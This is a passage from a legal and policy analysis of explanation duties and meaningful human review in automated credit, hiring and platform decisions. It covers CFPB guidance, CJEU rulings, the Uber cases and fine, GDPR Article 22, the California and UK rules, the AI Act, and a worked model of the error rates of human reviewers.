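American credit law places no restriction on the kind of model a lender uses, but its requirement to give the specific principal reasons for a refusal can have a similar effect. If a lender cannot determine those reasons, it cannot lawfully use the model to refuse credit.

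The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency for consumer finance, concluded in its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that lenders owed applicants precise reasons for their decisions, even if a model was too complex for the lenders to identify those reasons accurately. This account comes from a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *CFPB Circular 2022-03* (2022).

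A later circular, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2024), covered the CFPB's sample forms, on which lenders can tick a reason for refusal. Lenders that used artificial intelligence could not tick the nearest box if it did not accurately describe their reason. For example, if a model lowered Ana's score because of where she shops, the lender could not tick "insufficient income" as the reason.

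The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, together with dozens of other documents, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* list. The next day, the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy organization, published a note on the "continued vitality" of the withdrawn guidance. The phrase is fair for these two circulars, because they interpreted duties in the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rules, Regulation B, and withdrawing an interpretation does not repeal the law. Refused applicants still have a right to specific reasons, and the statute contains no exception for complicated models. But the CFPB no longer officially warns lenders that a model's complexity does not excuse them from giving those reasons, and a lender may now argue in court that it does.

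It is harder to say which models the duty excludes. If an approximate ranking from SHAP counts as a statement of the principal reasons, a lender can use almost any model. If correcting any one of the stated reasons must have been enough to reverse the refusal, a lender with a deep model can still comply by rerunning it with each entry changed in turn. Only a requirement to state exactly how much each fact contributed would limit lenders to models like the one that refused Tomas.

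### What Dun & Bradstreet had to explain

An Austrian customer who was refused a phone contract costing €10 a month received an explanation that was of little use. According to the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the company that assessed her credit told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that showed very good credit standing, although its actual assessment had treated her as unable to afford the contract.

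An Austrian court held in 2019 that the company had not told her enough. When she tried to enforce that decision, the city of Vienna replied that the company had already met its obligation, although the company had sent her nothing more since the decision. She went to court again, and the judges asked an expert what the company should disclose. The expert said it should disclose her data, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check this information, the company would also have to list scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

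That list suits a scorecard. Tomas's lender could fit the formula and his values on one page. A deep model has a formula too, but it may contain millions of parameters, and no factor has a fixed value because its effect depends on the other factors. If the CJEU had adopted the expert's list, it would have nearly excluded deep models from solely automated credit decisions.

The CJEU required the company to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure it actually applied. Neither the bare formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, so using an interpretable model is not enough to comply. For example, a lender that sent its customers an additive model with 300 terms would not comply, even though they could in principle use it to recalculate their scores.

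A lender with a deep model could comply by naming the data it used and adding truthful what-if statements. But the word "actually" seems to count against post hoc explanations that fit the model only loosely, such as a local surrogate, which is a separate model that the lender did not apply to anyone.

The CJEU also dealt with secrecy differently from the French judges. Dun & Bradstreet argued that a fuller explanation would reveal trade secrets. The CJEU ruled that the company must show the material to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the customer may see. In France, a public body that cannot reveal how its algorithm works may not let the algorithm decide alone.

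### A right to explanation when a person takes part

The Austrian customer's right concerned a solely automated decision, but Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also applies when a person makes the final decision. It covers decisions that organizations base on the output of certain high-risk systems, including systems for credit assessment, hiring, public benefits and migration. Someone affected by such a decision can ask the organization for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. To have this right, she must face legal or similarly significant effects and believe that the decision harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already give her this right.

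Article 86 appears to have applied since 2 August 2026, although recent EU amendments make the date open to argument. The amendments, known as the AI Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026. They postponed the obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (National Law Review, 2026). White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that the delay affects most of the obligations in Chapter III of the act. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the general application date has not changed except for provisions with dates of their own, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026).

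A lender could still object that the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are in Chapter III. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives December 2027 as the new date for the high-risk systems themselves, not only for the duties of those who build or use them. On that view, Ana's bank has no high-risk system yet and so owes no explanation under Article 86. Ana could reply that Article 86 refers to the systems listed in one of the act's annexes, and that the list already includes credit assessment. Her argument seems stronger, and a bank would be unwise to wait until December 2027 to comply with it.

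Article 86 restricts the choice of model only lightly. Ana's bank could tell her that its model estimated a 14% risk of default, above the 10% limit, and that an officer confirmed the refusal. This describes the model's role, but it may not give the "main elements" of the decision because it leaves out the missed payment. If courts require the bank to disclose the facts that mattered most, it will have to find them with the methods it would use for an American refusal letter.

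### Why "self-learning" and "unexplainable" are different

The French and EU rulings both define the excluded software by whether it changes its own rules while in use. This is a different question from whether a person can follow a decision:

| Model | Can a person follow each decision? | Does it change its rules while in use? |
|---|---|---|
| Table of points, fixed for a year | Yes | No |
| Table of points that software refits every night | Yes | Yes |
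| Deep network, trained once and then frozen | No | No |
| Deep network that keeps training on new cases | No | Yes |

A ban on self-learning models prohibits a readable table that updates itself from new data every night, but allows a neural network that is frozen before use, even if no one can explain its decisions. A ban on unexplainable models would prohibit the network and allow the table. A legislature worried about opacity that bans self-learning models instead will miss every deep model that its owner freezes before use. Freezing is a small burden on the owner, and it lets developers test the exact version that will make decisions about people.

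Self-learning causes problems even when every version is readable. A parent who applies for a nursery place on Monday may get a different result from one who applies with an identical file on Tuesday. By the time the first parent appeals, the town may have overwritten the table it used in her case. The new version may also be untested. The senators were complaining about this when they said that citizens cannot read rules that change by themselves, and their complaint would apply equally to a table of five lines. The town could solve the appeal problem by keeping a copy of each version, but an official would still have to approve the changes.

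Approval means much more when the official can read what changed in the model. An official who compares two versions of a points table can see that single parents now get 9 points instead of 12, and can ask why. She can compare how two versions of a deep network perform on test cases, such as how many single parents each would accept, but she cannot read what changed in the network. Neither ruling specifies what an official must know before she approves a new version. If signing a test report is enough, a town could retrain a deep network every month without breaking the ban on self-revision.

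Some newer models do not fit the distinction between frozen and learning models. TabPFN, a pretrained network that predicts from a table of past cases, never changes its parameters while in use. But if a lender adds yesterday's repayments and defaults to the table each morning, two applicants with identical files can get different results on different days. The lender could correctly argue that the network is frozen, and the applicant could correctly argue that the weighting of the criteria changes daily without anyone's approval. The same problem arises when a language model with fixed parameters reads a folder of recent decisions before assessing a new application.

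A better rule would refer to what the applicant experiences. For example, it could require that the same file produce the same result until a named official approves a change. This would cover TabPFN, the language model and the table that changes overnight, and an inspector could test compliance by submitting the same file twice. The law would need a separate provision for opacity.

### A list of permitted models

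The simplest rule against opaque models would list the kinds of model that organizations may use. A law might allow scorecards with up to ten lines, rule lists with up to eight rules, decision trees with up to 16 leaves, and additive models with up to 12 features and no interactions. An inspector could check compliance by counting, and a lender would know whether a model was allowed before spending money on it. The passenger directive's requirement of pre-determined criteria comes closest among the laws discussed here, but it leaves open which kinds of criteria qualify, as the commentators' disagreement shows.

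The limits on size are essential, because an additive model with 300 terms would be permitted in form but nobody could use it. A lender could still evade them by combining 40 facts into one feature called "stability index" to stay within the limit of 12, or by putting another company's deep-model score on a single line. The law would therefore have to limit the inputs too.

Lists also become outdated. One written before explainable boosting machines existed would probably have allowed only straight-line additive models, with some loss of accuracy. A regulator could update the list more easily than a parliament could, but developers of a new interpretable model would still have to wait. The loss would be greater for images, because a strict list would exclude even concept bottleneck models and prototype networks. A list is therefore much better suited to decisions based on a few well-understood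 features, such as whether to approve an ordinary loan, than to reading X-rays.

### A test of explainability

The French ruling and *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* instead require organizations to explain what they did, and leave them to choose a model that makes this possible. Lawmakers then do not need to predict which models people will invent, and a lender with a 300-term formula gains no advantage from using an officially interpretable form. The drawback is uncertainty about what counts as an adequate explanation. In the Austrian case, which concerned a dispute about €10 a month, the court found against the company in October 2019, but the CJEU did not say what kind of explanation the customer could expect until February 2025.

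Which models pass depends on how strict the test is. In a strict version, a lender would give an examiner its explanation of the rule and 100 files she had not seen, and she would have to predict at least 95 of the results. Anyone with Ana's table of points could predict all 100. A lender with a deep model would probably fail unless the model behaved almost like a simple rule, and then the lender could use that rule instead.

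A weaker version would require the lender to list each entry that would have reversed a refusal if it alone had been corrected. A lender with a deep model can also do this. The list would help applicants correct errors but not object to the rule.

If a law says only that decisions must be "explainable", an organization will probably choose the weaker meaning. A legislature that wants to exclude deep models should adopt something like the prediction test. If it only wants people to be able to correct errors, it should say so and require the list of reversing entries, because a ban on deep models would restrict more than that goal requires.

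### A duty to justify a deep model

Rudin proposes forbidding a black box only when an interpretable model performs equally well. She also suggests a milder rule, which would require organizations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Under the ban, a hospital could keep a deep model for mammograms if it showed that the best interpretable model found fewer cancers. A lender whose scorecard performed as well as its neural network would have to use the scorecard. Under the milder rule, the lender could keep the network but would have to report the scorecard's accuracy publicly.

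Whoever applies the rule must decide what "equally well" means, which depends partly on sample size. Suppose an interpretable model classifies 72.0% of test cases correctly and a deep model 72.7%, and the two disagree on 8% of cases. On n test cases, the typical sampling error in the difference is about √(0.08 / n). With 1,000 cases this is 0.9 percentage points, larger than the 0.7-point gap, so the test cannot show which model is better. With 10,000 cases it is about 0.3 points, and the same gap would be fairly good evidence that the deep model is better.

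The burden of proof therefore decides many cases. If the lender must prove that its deep model is better, it will usually be unable to do so with a small dataset and will have to use the interpretable model. If a regulator must prove that the interpretable model is as good, the lender will usually keep the deep model. Since the lender has the data and wants an exception, it seems fair to put the burden on the lender. The law could also set a margin, such as requiring a deep model to classify at least one percentage point more cases correctly. The right margin depends on how much harm an error does, and is likely to be smaller for cancer diagnosis than for credit decisions.

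A lender that wants to keep its deep model also has a reason to build a poor scorecard for comparison. It might use straight lines to fit curved relationships, or spend much less time on the scorecard than on the deep model. An independent laboratory could run the comparison on the lender's records, or the regulator could publish an anonymized dataset and let anyone submit an interpretable model, much as FICO's competition did unintentionally. Both options cost money, and the lender would have to repeat the comparison when its data or the available models changed.

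This duty fits the evidence on accuracy better than a fixed list does, because it allows for the difference between tabular data and images or text. But it doesn't help applicants if the deep model is more accurate. Ana would know that the bank had a good statistical reason for choosing its model, but she would still need a separate right to find out why the bank refused her.

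## What the law counts as genuine human review

EU law treats a decision differently once a person takes a real part in it, and judges and regulators have had to define what that means. A bank that wants to keep its deep model can have a loan officer sign off on every refusal, but a signature alone isn't enough. The rules differ on what else the officer must know, read and be free to do.

### Article 22 and the reviewer who can change the result

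Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The regulation gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) treats this right as a prohibition in principle, so an organization can break it even if the person affected never objects.

The prohibition has three exceptions. Software may decide alone if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorizes it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person can contest the result, give their point of view and ask for a human to intervene. Further conditions apply to decisions that use sensitive data.

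Data protection authorities in the EU interpret "necessary" narrowly. Saving time or money does not make automation necessary if a less intrusive method would work. The authorities accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one job may need software to remove the irrelevant ones before anyone can read the rest. It would be much harder for a bank that receives 30 loan applications a day to make that argument.

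It is often easier for the bank to argue that its decisions are not solely automated. The authorities accept this if a person reviews the software's recommendation and considers other factors before deciding. They do not accept token human involvement, such as an employee who routinely applies the software's results without influencing them. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

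Each part of this test can fail separately. Ana's loan officer may be allowed to approve loans of up to €10,000, but she has no real authority if a manager has to countersign every departure from the model and always refuses. She may have real authority but not know whether a 14% risk is high, or what could make the figure wrong. Or she may be experienced and independent, but see only "14%, refuse" on her screen. Without the payment history, she cannot consider all the relevant data or find the missed payment that belongs to another customer.

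The test requires her to be able to reach her own conclusion about Ana, which in principle she can do from the file, whatever model is used. She does not need to know how the model arrived at 14%. In this respect the test is less strict than the CJEU's ruling on air passengers, which requires staff to check every match individually. The judges thought an opaque program could make that check pointless.

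The Dutch Data Protection Authority has tried to turn these few words into guidance organizations can use. Its consultation draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), draws on European guidelines, research, the few available court decisions and the experience of the authority's staff. The final version followed in July 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025), the authority expects assessors to consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm did not use as inputs.

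This goes beyond checking the model's work. Suppose Ana really did miss a payment in a month when she was in hospital. Checking whether the 23 entries in the file are correct would reveal no error, but an officer who follows the Dutch guidance also has to take the hospital stay into account, even though the model has no field for it.

### When the score is already the decision

In *OQ v Land Hessen*, the CJEU had to decide whether a company can make an automated decision about someone when a different company refuses that person. The case is better known as *SCHUFA*, after the German credit information agency that calculates how likely people are to repay and sells these scores to banks and other businesses. A lender turned down a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her.

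OQ asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse found no breach, so OQ went to court, and the German judges asked the CJEU whether the score itself was an automated decision.

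The CJEU checked the three conditions in Article 22. It interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score. SCHUFA's software produced the score without human involvement, so the calculation was solely automated. For the third condition, a significant effect, the CJEU relied on the German court's finding that banks refused a consumer's loan application in almost all cases when the score was low. Where a lender "draws strongly" on a score, producing the score is itself a decision about the applicant, and SCHUFA may do it only under one of Article 22's exceptions.

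The judges were also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain OQ's score. She would have a right to an explanation only from the bank, which could not give one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. Putting the duty on SCHUFA lets her get the explanation from the company that did the calculation.

Under the ruling, adding a person at the end of a lender's process may change little. Even if an officer reads each file and signs each refusal, the score could still be an automated decision when low scores almost always lead to refusals.

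The CJEU gave no percentage for "almost always". Suppose 1,000 applicants score below the limit and the bank's officers refuse 990 of them. That count would be the same whether the officers followed the score without thinking or studied every file and found the score nearly always right. A bank could also lower the count, without protecting anyone, by telling its officers to approve a few low-scoring applicants at random. A high number of refusals is therefore a reason to investigate, but what the officers read and whom they telephoned would be better evidence of genuine review.

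It is also unclear how far the ruling applies to a bank that calculates its own scores, as Ana's does. The argument about the gap doesn't fit her case, because her bank has both the model and the duty to explain. But the broad meaning of "decision" doesn't depend on how many companies are involved. If the score at Ana's bank settles nearly every application, she could argue that the score is the decision and the officer only announces it. The bank could answer that the CJEU was dealing with three parties and wanted to stop them from avoiding the rules by splitting up a single decision. That answer is reasonable as long as the bank's officers do more than announce results.

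Authorities have since used Article 22 against other credit checks. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) reports that an Austrian ruling in September 2025 found automated credit scoring indicators unlawful. It also reports that a Berlin court in August 2026 upheld an order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks on customers before visiting their homes.

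### Uber's reviewers in Kraków

SCHUFA had no reviewer, so the CJEU did not need to decide how good a reviewer must be. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had already decided that question in April 2023, in several cases that drivers brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola.

In one case, Uber had closed the accounts of drivers it accused of fraud after its software flagged unusual patterns in their trips. Uber said a risk team in Kraków, Poland, had then examined the drivers' cases and decided to close the accounts, so the decisions were not solely automated. A lower court accepted this in 2021.

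The appeal judges thought Uber had failed to show that the employees' part in the decisions was much more than symbolic. Uber had not made clear what qualifications or knowledge the employees had, and nobody had spoken to the drivers before closing their accounts. Uber knew how the Kraków team worked, and it lost because it had not shown enough of that work. The drivers did not need to prove that the team had rubber-stamped the software's results.

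To show that its human review is competent, a company should be able to say who the reviewers are, what training they have and what they looked at in a particular case. The ruling also suggests that hearing from the affected person before a serious decision can matter. For example, a driver accused of taking detours to raise the fare may know that a road was closed, which the software's trip record may not include.

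The other rulings were mainly about disclosure. The court ordered Uber to explain how it used automated decisions to allocate rides and set fares. Ola had to explain its use of drivers' earnings profiles and of scores estimating the probability of fraud. A driver can hardly contest a fraud score if he doesn't know it exists. Both companies had objected that these explanations would reveal trade secrets, but the judges did not accept that as a reason to withhold everything.

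### The fine of August 2026

Uber's disputes with its drivers led to a much larger case when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights group, complained to the French regulator on behalf of more than 170 drivers. Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam, so the Dutch authority took over the investigation. On 21 August 2026 it announced a fine of €824,990,000.

The authority objected to two practices. Uber's software suspended drivers' accounts when it detected possible fraud. It also suspended accounts when passengers rated drivers too low, and closed them permanently if the ratings stayed low. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator CNIL, the problem was that there was no human intervention at all. Drivers with blocked accounts could not accept rides, so they lost their income from Uber.

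The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions. A message that an account is closed does not explain how the software reached that result. Uber has stopped both violations, according to the authority, which dates them to the years from 2018 to 2022. (Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights*, gives 2020 to 2022.)

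*Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (Sterling) reports Uber's objections to the decision. Uber says its policies include human reviews and a chance for drivers to dispute a suspension. It says fraud suspensions were usually brief and did not become permanent without a human review. It denies ever automating permanent deactivations. It also calls the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, with 126 in Europe deactivated for low ratings in 2021.

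The third objection concerns the facts, and reports of Uber's position differ. Sterling writes that Uber denies ever having automated such decisions, while Gore-Langton writes that Uber says it no longer does so. If employees did review the permanent closures, the quality of their reviews will have to be assessed on appeal, as it was by the Amsterdam judges in 2023.

Article 22 may not cover brief suspensions, because it applies only to decisions with a serious effect, and regulators consider, among other things, whether the effect is prolonged. Losing access for 20 minutes is an annoyance, but losing it for two weeks may leave a driver unable to pay the rent. The authority could reply that a suspended driver doesn't know how long the suspension will last, and that an algorithm which stops someone's income has a serious effect from the first day. A court might still treat very short suspensions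 differently.

The authority's main complaint was that the decisions "should have been looked at first by a human being", as its deputy chair, Monique Verdier, put it. Letting the driver dispute the suspension afterwards does not resolve that complaint. A platform might argue that it has to stop suspected fraud immediately and can't wait for an employee to review the case. It would then need to show that the automatic suspension fits one of the exceptions, and give the driver a quick way to reach a person.

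The figure of 126 drivers is a poor measure of the size of the case because it covers one year and leaves out the fraud suspensions, but it is still relevant to whether the fine is proportionate. PPC Land puts the fine at about 1.85% of Uber's 2025 worldwide turnover of €44.5 billion, against a legal maximum of 4%, or roughly €1.78 billion. The authority based the fine on turnover, so dividing it by the number of drivers would not show how the authority set the amount.

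Sterling reported on the day of the announcement that Uber would appeal, and PPC Land writes that it has done so. The fine may be reduced or annulled. According to a May 2026 analysis cited by PPC Land, close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in fines announced under the GDPR had been annulled or was under challenge.

If the authority is right about the facts, this was an easy case. The authority found no reviewer, so it did not have to say how much time, training or independence a reviewer needs. The 2023 judgment is more useful to a company that already employs reviewers and wants to know whether their work is good enough.

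### A readable rule can still break the law

Article 22 is not limited to complicated models, as ratings show most clearly. Suppose a platform closes the account of every driver whose average over the last 100 rated trips is below 4.6 stars, and a driver named Karim has an average of 4.58. He can see all his ratings, add them up and confirm that the platform applied its rule correctly. The rule uses no machine learning and is simple enough for any list of permitted models.

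If the software closes Karim's account and nobody looks at the case, the decision is still solely automated. The effect is serious because Karim depends on the platform for his income. The closure is therefore unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies, even if the software is simple.

A person might notice things that the average doesn't show. If the app sent Karim to the wrong entrance all evening and four annoyed passengers gave him one star, those ratings lowered his average by up to 0.16, and without them he would be well above the limit. Other passengers may have marked him down because of his accent. The reason given for the decision, an average of 4.58 against a limit of 4.6, is completely faithful to how the system decided but includes none of this.

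To comply, the platform could send an employee a list of drivers rated below 4.6. She would read the comments, ask Karim what happened and be free to leave his account open. If she instead selected everyone on the list and clicked "confirm", the decisions would still be solely automated.

Using an interpretable model doesn't exempt an organization from the rules on human review. A lender that uses a points table has the same duty under Article 22 as one that uses a deep neural network, although the points table may make the duty easier for its officers to carry out.

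### The proposal to change Article 22

The European Commission wants to rewrite Article 22 of the GDPR, the basis for the fine. Its Digital Omnibus, proposed in November 2025, would amend the GDPR and other digital laws. It is separate from the AI Omnibus, which postponed parts of the AI Act. PPC Land's account of the Uber decision in August 2026 still describes the new Article 22 as a proposal, so the current text continues to apply.

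The new version would list the conditions under which software may decide alone, instead of beginning with a right not to be subject to such decisions. The change is smaller than it sounds, because the CJEU already interprets the right as a prohibition with exceptions, and the three exceptions for contract, law and consent would remain the same.

The proposal's change to the contract exception matters more, because it would let an organization rely on the exception even if a person could have made the decision. At present, Ana's bank has to explain why a loan officer could not have decided, and with only 30 applications a day it has no good explanation. The proposal would remove that requirement. The bank would still have to show that it needed the decision for the contract, but checking whether a borrower can repay seems to meet that condition easily.

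PPC Land rightly remarks that the analysis of Uber's conduct would have been different if the proposal had been law at the time, but Uber would not necessarily have won. It would have had to show that closing accounts for low ratings was necessary for its contracts with drivers, and it would also have owed drivers information and access to a human reviewer. The proposal would mainly move human review from before the decision to after it, where it helps only those who ask. The Dutch authority's survey, which PPC Land also reports, found that nearly two in five people in the Netherlands did not know they had a right to human intervention.

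### California's definition of human involvement

California's privacy regulator sets some similar requirements in its three-clause definition of human involvement. The definition is part of the state's regulations on automated decision-making technology, which businesses must comply with from 1 January 2027. The regulations apply to significant decisions, including those about jobs, housing, education, healthcare and lending. A business that uses technology to replace or substantially replace human decision-making in these areas must inform people and, in many cases, let them opt out. These duties don't apply if the decisions have human involvement, which requires the person involved to meet all three clauses.

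The first clause requires the reviewer to know how to interpret the technology's output and use it to make the decision. This is more specific than "competence" in the European test. A loan officer could have 20 years of lending experience and still not know whether a score of 571 is close to the cutoff. If the model was trained only on people with regular salaries, she should also know that its estimate for a self-employed applicant is less reliable. She can know both without being able to follow the calculation, so this clause does not exclude deep models.

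Under the second clause, the officer must review and analyse the output, together with any other information relevant to making or changing the decision. This is close to the European duty to consider all relevant data. The requirement to analyse is hard to meet with a long queue. An officer who handles 240 files in an eight-hour shift has two minutes for each. If it takes five minutes to read a payment history, she cannot have analysed every history, even if the bank's manual requires it. The clause sets no minimum time, but the number of files per shift can show that the required analysis was not done.

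The third clause requires authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis. The link to analysis is useful because reviewers may be able to change some outcomes without being able to act on what they concluded from the file. For example, a bank might let officers correct typing errors but forbid them to override the model's risk assessment.

Ana would benefit less from these rules than the list of decisions suggests. California's privacy act exempts personal information covered by the federal financial privacy law, so much of ordinary bank lending falls outside the regulations. Employees and job applicants would benefit more.

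California legislators have tried to go further on dismissals. SB 7, which they passed in 2025, would have prohibited employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss a worker. If an employer relied mainly on software, a human reviewer would have had to collect and examine other relevant information as well. This duty is stronger than the duty to analyse what is relevant, because a reviewer who has only the software's file has to look for more. It would have dealt directly with the fault in Uber's Kraków reviews, where nobody had asked the drivers. The governor vetoed SB 7, and SB 947 took up dismissals again in 2026.

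### Colorado and the United Kingdom

Colorado's first law on automated decisions, SB 24-205 of 2024, let people appeal an adverse decision and required the appeal to allow for human review "if technically feasible". That condition is odd because it is nearly always technically feasible for a person to read a file, and the usual obstacle is cost. The law also did not specify what the reviewer had to know or do, so a company could have offered a reviewer who had two minutes and no access to the payment history. The legislature passed another law on the subject, SB 26-189, in 2026, but an order limits its enforcement.

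The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced its version of Article 22. The Act counts a decision as solely automated if no person played a meaningful part in it. To judge whether involvement is meaningful, an organization must consider how far it reached the decision by profiling, which means using software to evaluate a person's characteristics or predict her behaviour.

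Unlike the Californian regulations, the act doesn't list what a reviewer must know or do, but its reference to profiling gives some guidance. If an officer bases a refusal on her own reading of a payment history, little of the decision comes from profiling. If she bases it on a predicted 14% risk of default, most of it does, and the British bank has to explain what she added. Ministers can also make regulations that declare a particular kind of involvement meaningful or not. They could use this power to protect people, for instance by ruling out bulk approvals, or to accept a weak form of review that suits an industry.

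The act also reduces the consequences of lacking genuine review. The EU prohibits decisions made without it unless an exception applies. In the UK, an organization may generally make such decisions if it informs people, lets them comment and contest the result, and provides human intervention on request. The UK's stricter limits now apply mainly to decisions that use sensitive data. A British lender that decides an ordinary loan application without meaningful human involvement has to offer these safeguards, while a German lender may have broken the law by making the decision at all.

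### Oversight under the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires a company that builds a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The Dutch Data Protection Authority says this article further clarifies the purpose of human involvement, which is to protect people from the harmful effects of algorithmic decisions.

Under the article, the system must enable an overseer, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand its capacities and limits, notice when it is behaving strangely, and interpret its output correctly. She must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias, which none of the other laws mentions by name. An overseer who is aware of this bias may still fail to resist it, and experiments on reviewers are a better guide than the article to how often people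 resist it.

For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police, border and asylum work. This is the most exact requirement in any of these laws. An inspector can count how many people confirmed a match, but has no comparable way to measure whether an overseer "understands" a system.

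A separate article requires organizations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them in it. The organizations must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. The logs may show that the model produced a figure of 14% at 10:02 and that the bank refused the loan at 10:03, but not necessarily whether the officer opened the payment history in between, which is what Ana would want to know.

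The AI Omnibus delays these duties for credit, hiring and benefits systems until 2 December 2027. Article 22 of the GDPR applies both before and after that date, and complying with one law does not guarantee compliance with the other. For example, a developer can give a bank excellent tools for overriding the model, but the bank's decisions will still be solely automated under Article 22 if its officers never use those tools to examine a case.

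### The tests side by side

The table compares the reviewer's position under the four sets of rules that describe it in most detail. The GDPR row shows how the EU's data protection authorities interpret the regulation, because the article's only wording on this point is "solely".

| Rules | Information | Competence | Time | Authority | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | All relevant data, including anything the person adds on appeal | Enough to change the decision | No minimum, but a review on appeal must be thorough | Can change the decision and has actual influence on results | The organization records how far and at what stage people are involved, as part of its impact assessment |
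| California's regulations | The output and any other relevant information | Knows how to interpret and use the output | No minimum | Can make or change the decision on the basis of her own analysis | None in the definition |
| UK act of 2025 | No list, but the extent of profiling counts | Not specified | No minimum | Not specified beyond "meaningful" involvement | None in the definition |
| AI Act, Article 14 and the duties of users | Enough about the system's capacities and limits to interpret its output | Necessary competence and training, and awareness of automation bias | No minimum | Can disregard, override or reverse the output | Automatic logs, kept for at least six months |

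## How many errors human reviewers catch

None of these laws specifies how many of a model's errors a reviewer must catch. A bank can give its loan officers time, training and full authority and still make more wrong decisions than the model alone would have, because officers also change correct outputs.

The result depends on three numbers. The first, e, is the share of the model's outputs that are wrong. The *catch rate*, d, is the share of those wrong outputs that reviewers correct. The *wrongful override rate*, f, is the share of right outputs that they change to wrong ones. For yes-or-no decisions,

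error after review = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

The first term covers the errors that reviewers miss, and the second covers the errors they add.

Suppose Ana's bank receives 10,000 applications and its model is wrong about 800 of them (8%). Officers who catch 30% of these errors correct 240. If they also wrongly override 3% of the 9,200 right outputs, they add 276 new errors, and the bank ends up with 836 wrong decisions (8.4%), slightly more than without review. Officers who catch 60% of the errors and wrongly override 1% of the right outputs correct 480 errors and add 92, which leaves 412 wrong decisions (4.1%).

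### The break-even point

Review reduces errors only if reviewers correct more than they add, so ed must be greater than (1 − e)f. Dividing both sides by ef gives

d / f > (1 − e) / e

With an error rate of 8%, the right-hand side is 0.92 / 0.08 = 11.5. The first group of officers has a ratio of 10, just below this threshold, and the second has a ratio of 60, well above it. To meet the threshold, more than half of the changes that reviewers make must be corrections.

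It is harder for reviewers to reduce errors when the model is more accurate. The break-even ratio is 2.6 for a model that is wrong 28% of the time, like some of those trained on the FICO loan data, and 49 for one that is wrong 2% of the time. It is at most 0.2 at the EU's passenger information units, where at least five out of six matches were false. Staff there would reduce errors even by rejecting matches at random, though they would also discard real suspects.

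The formula counts all errors equally, but a bank may not want to. If the first group's 240 corrections all helped people the model had wrongly refused, and its 276 new errors were loans to people who later defaulted, the bank's customers might still prefer that officers review the model's decisions.

The share of outputs that reviewers change is a poor guide to whether they help. The first group of officers changes 5.2% of the model's outputs and the second changes 5.7%, but one group adds errors and the other removes almost half of the model's errors. An inspector who counted overrides could hardly tell the groups apart. Yet some official guidance treats decisions as solely automated if people agree with the software too often, as Green notes in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022).

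### Why reviewers follow wrong advice and reject good advice

Automation bias makes reviewers catch fewer errors. Psychologists distinguish two kinds of error it causes. In an *omission error*, the reviewer fails to act because the software raised no alarm, as when a loan officer approves a loan without noticing that the applicant's income was entered twice. In a *commission error*, the reviewer follows the software's wrong advice despite having evidence against it, such as a bank statement showing that the applicant paid on time.

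Experts make these errors too. The EDPS describes a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with classifications suggested by an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, their accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience. Green cites research which found that London police using live facial recognition thought its matches were right about three times as often as they were. He also reports that automation bias persists after training and after explicit instructions to check the system.

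Automation bias alone, though, cannot push the error rate above what it would be without review, because review adds errors only when people reject correct outputs. An officer who accepts every output has a catch rate and a wrongful override rate of zero, so the error rate stays at 8%. Her review still wastes the bank's money and gives Ana false reassurance.

*Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to disregard a model after seeing it make mistakes, even if it is more accurate than one's own judgement. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) observe in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that researchers have mostly found automation bias in tasks such as flying a plane or diagnosing a patient, where a person could in principle know the right answer, and algorithm aversion in forecasting, where every method is sometimes wrong. Lending involves forecasting, so a loan officer will regularly see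 the model fail and may come to trust it less than she should.

People may also follow advice more readily when it fits what they already believe, which researchers call *selective adherence*. An officer who distrusts the self-employed might accept every refusal of a self-employed applicant and look closely only at refusals of salaried applicants. Her average catch rate could look respectable even if it were close to zero for the self-employed.

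### People and models compared with either alone

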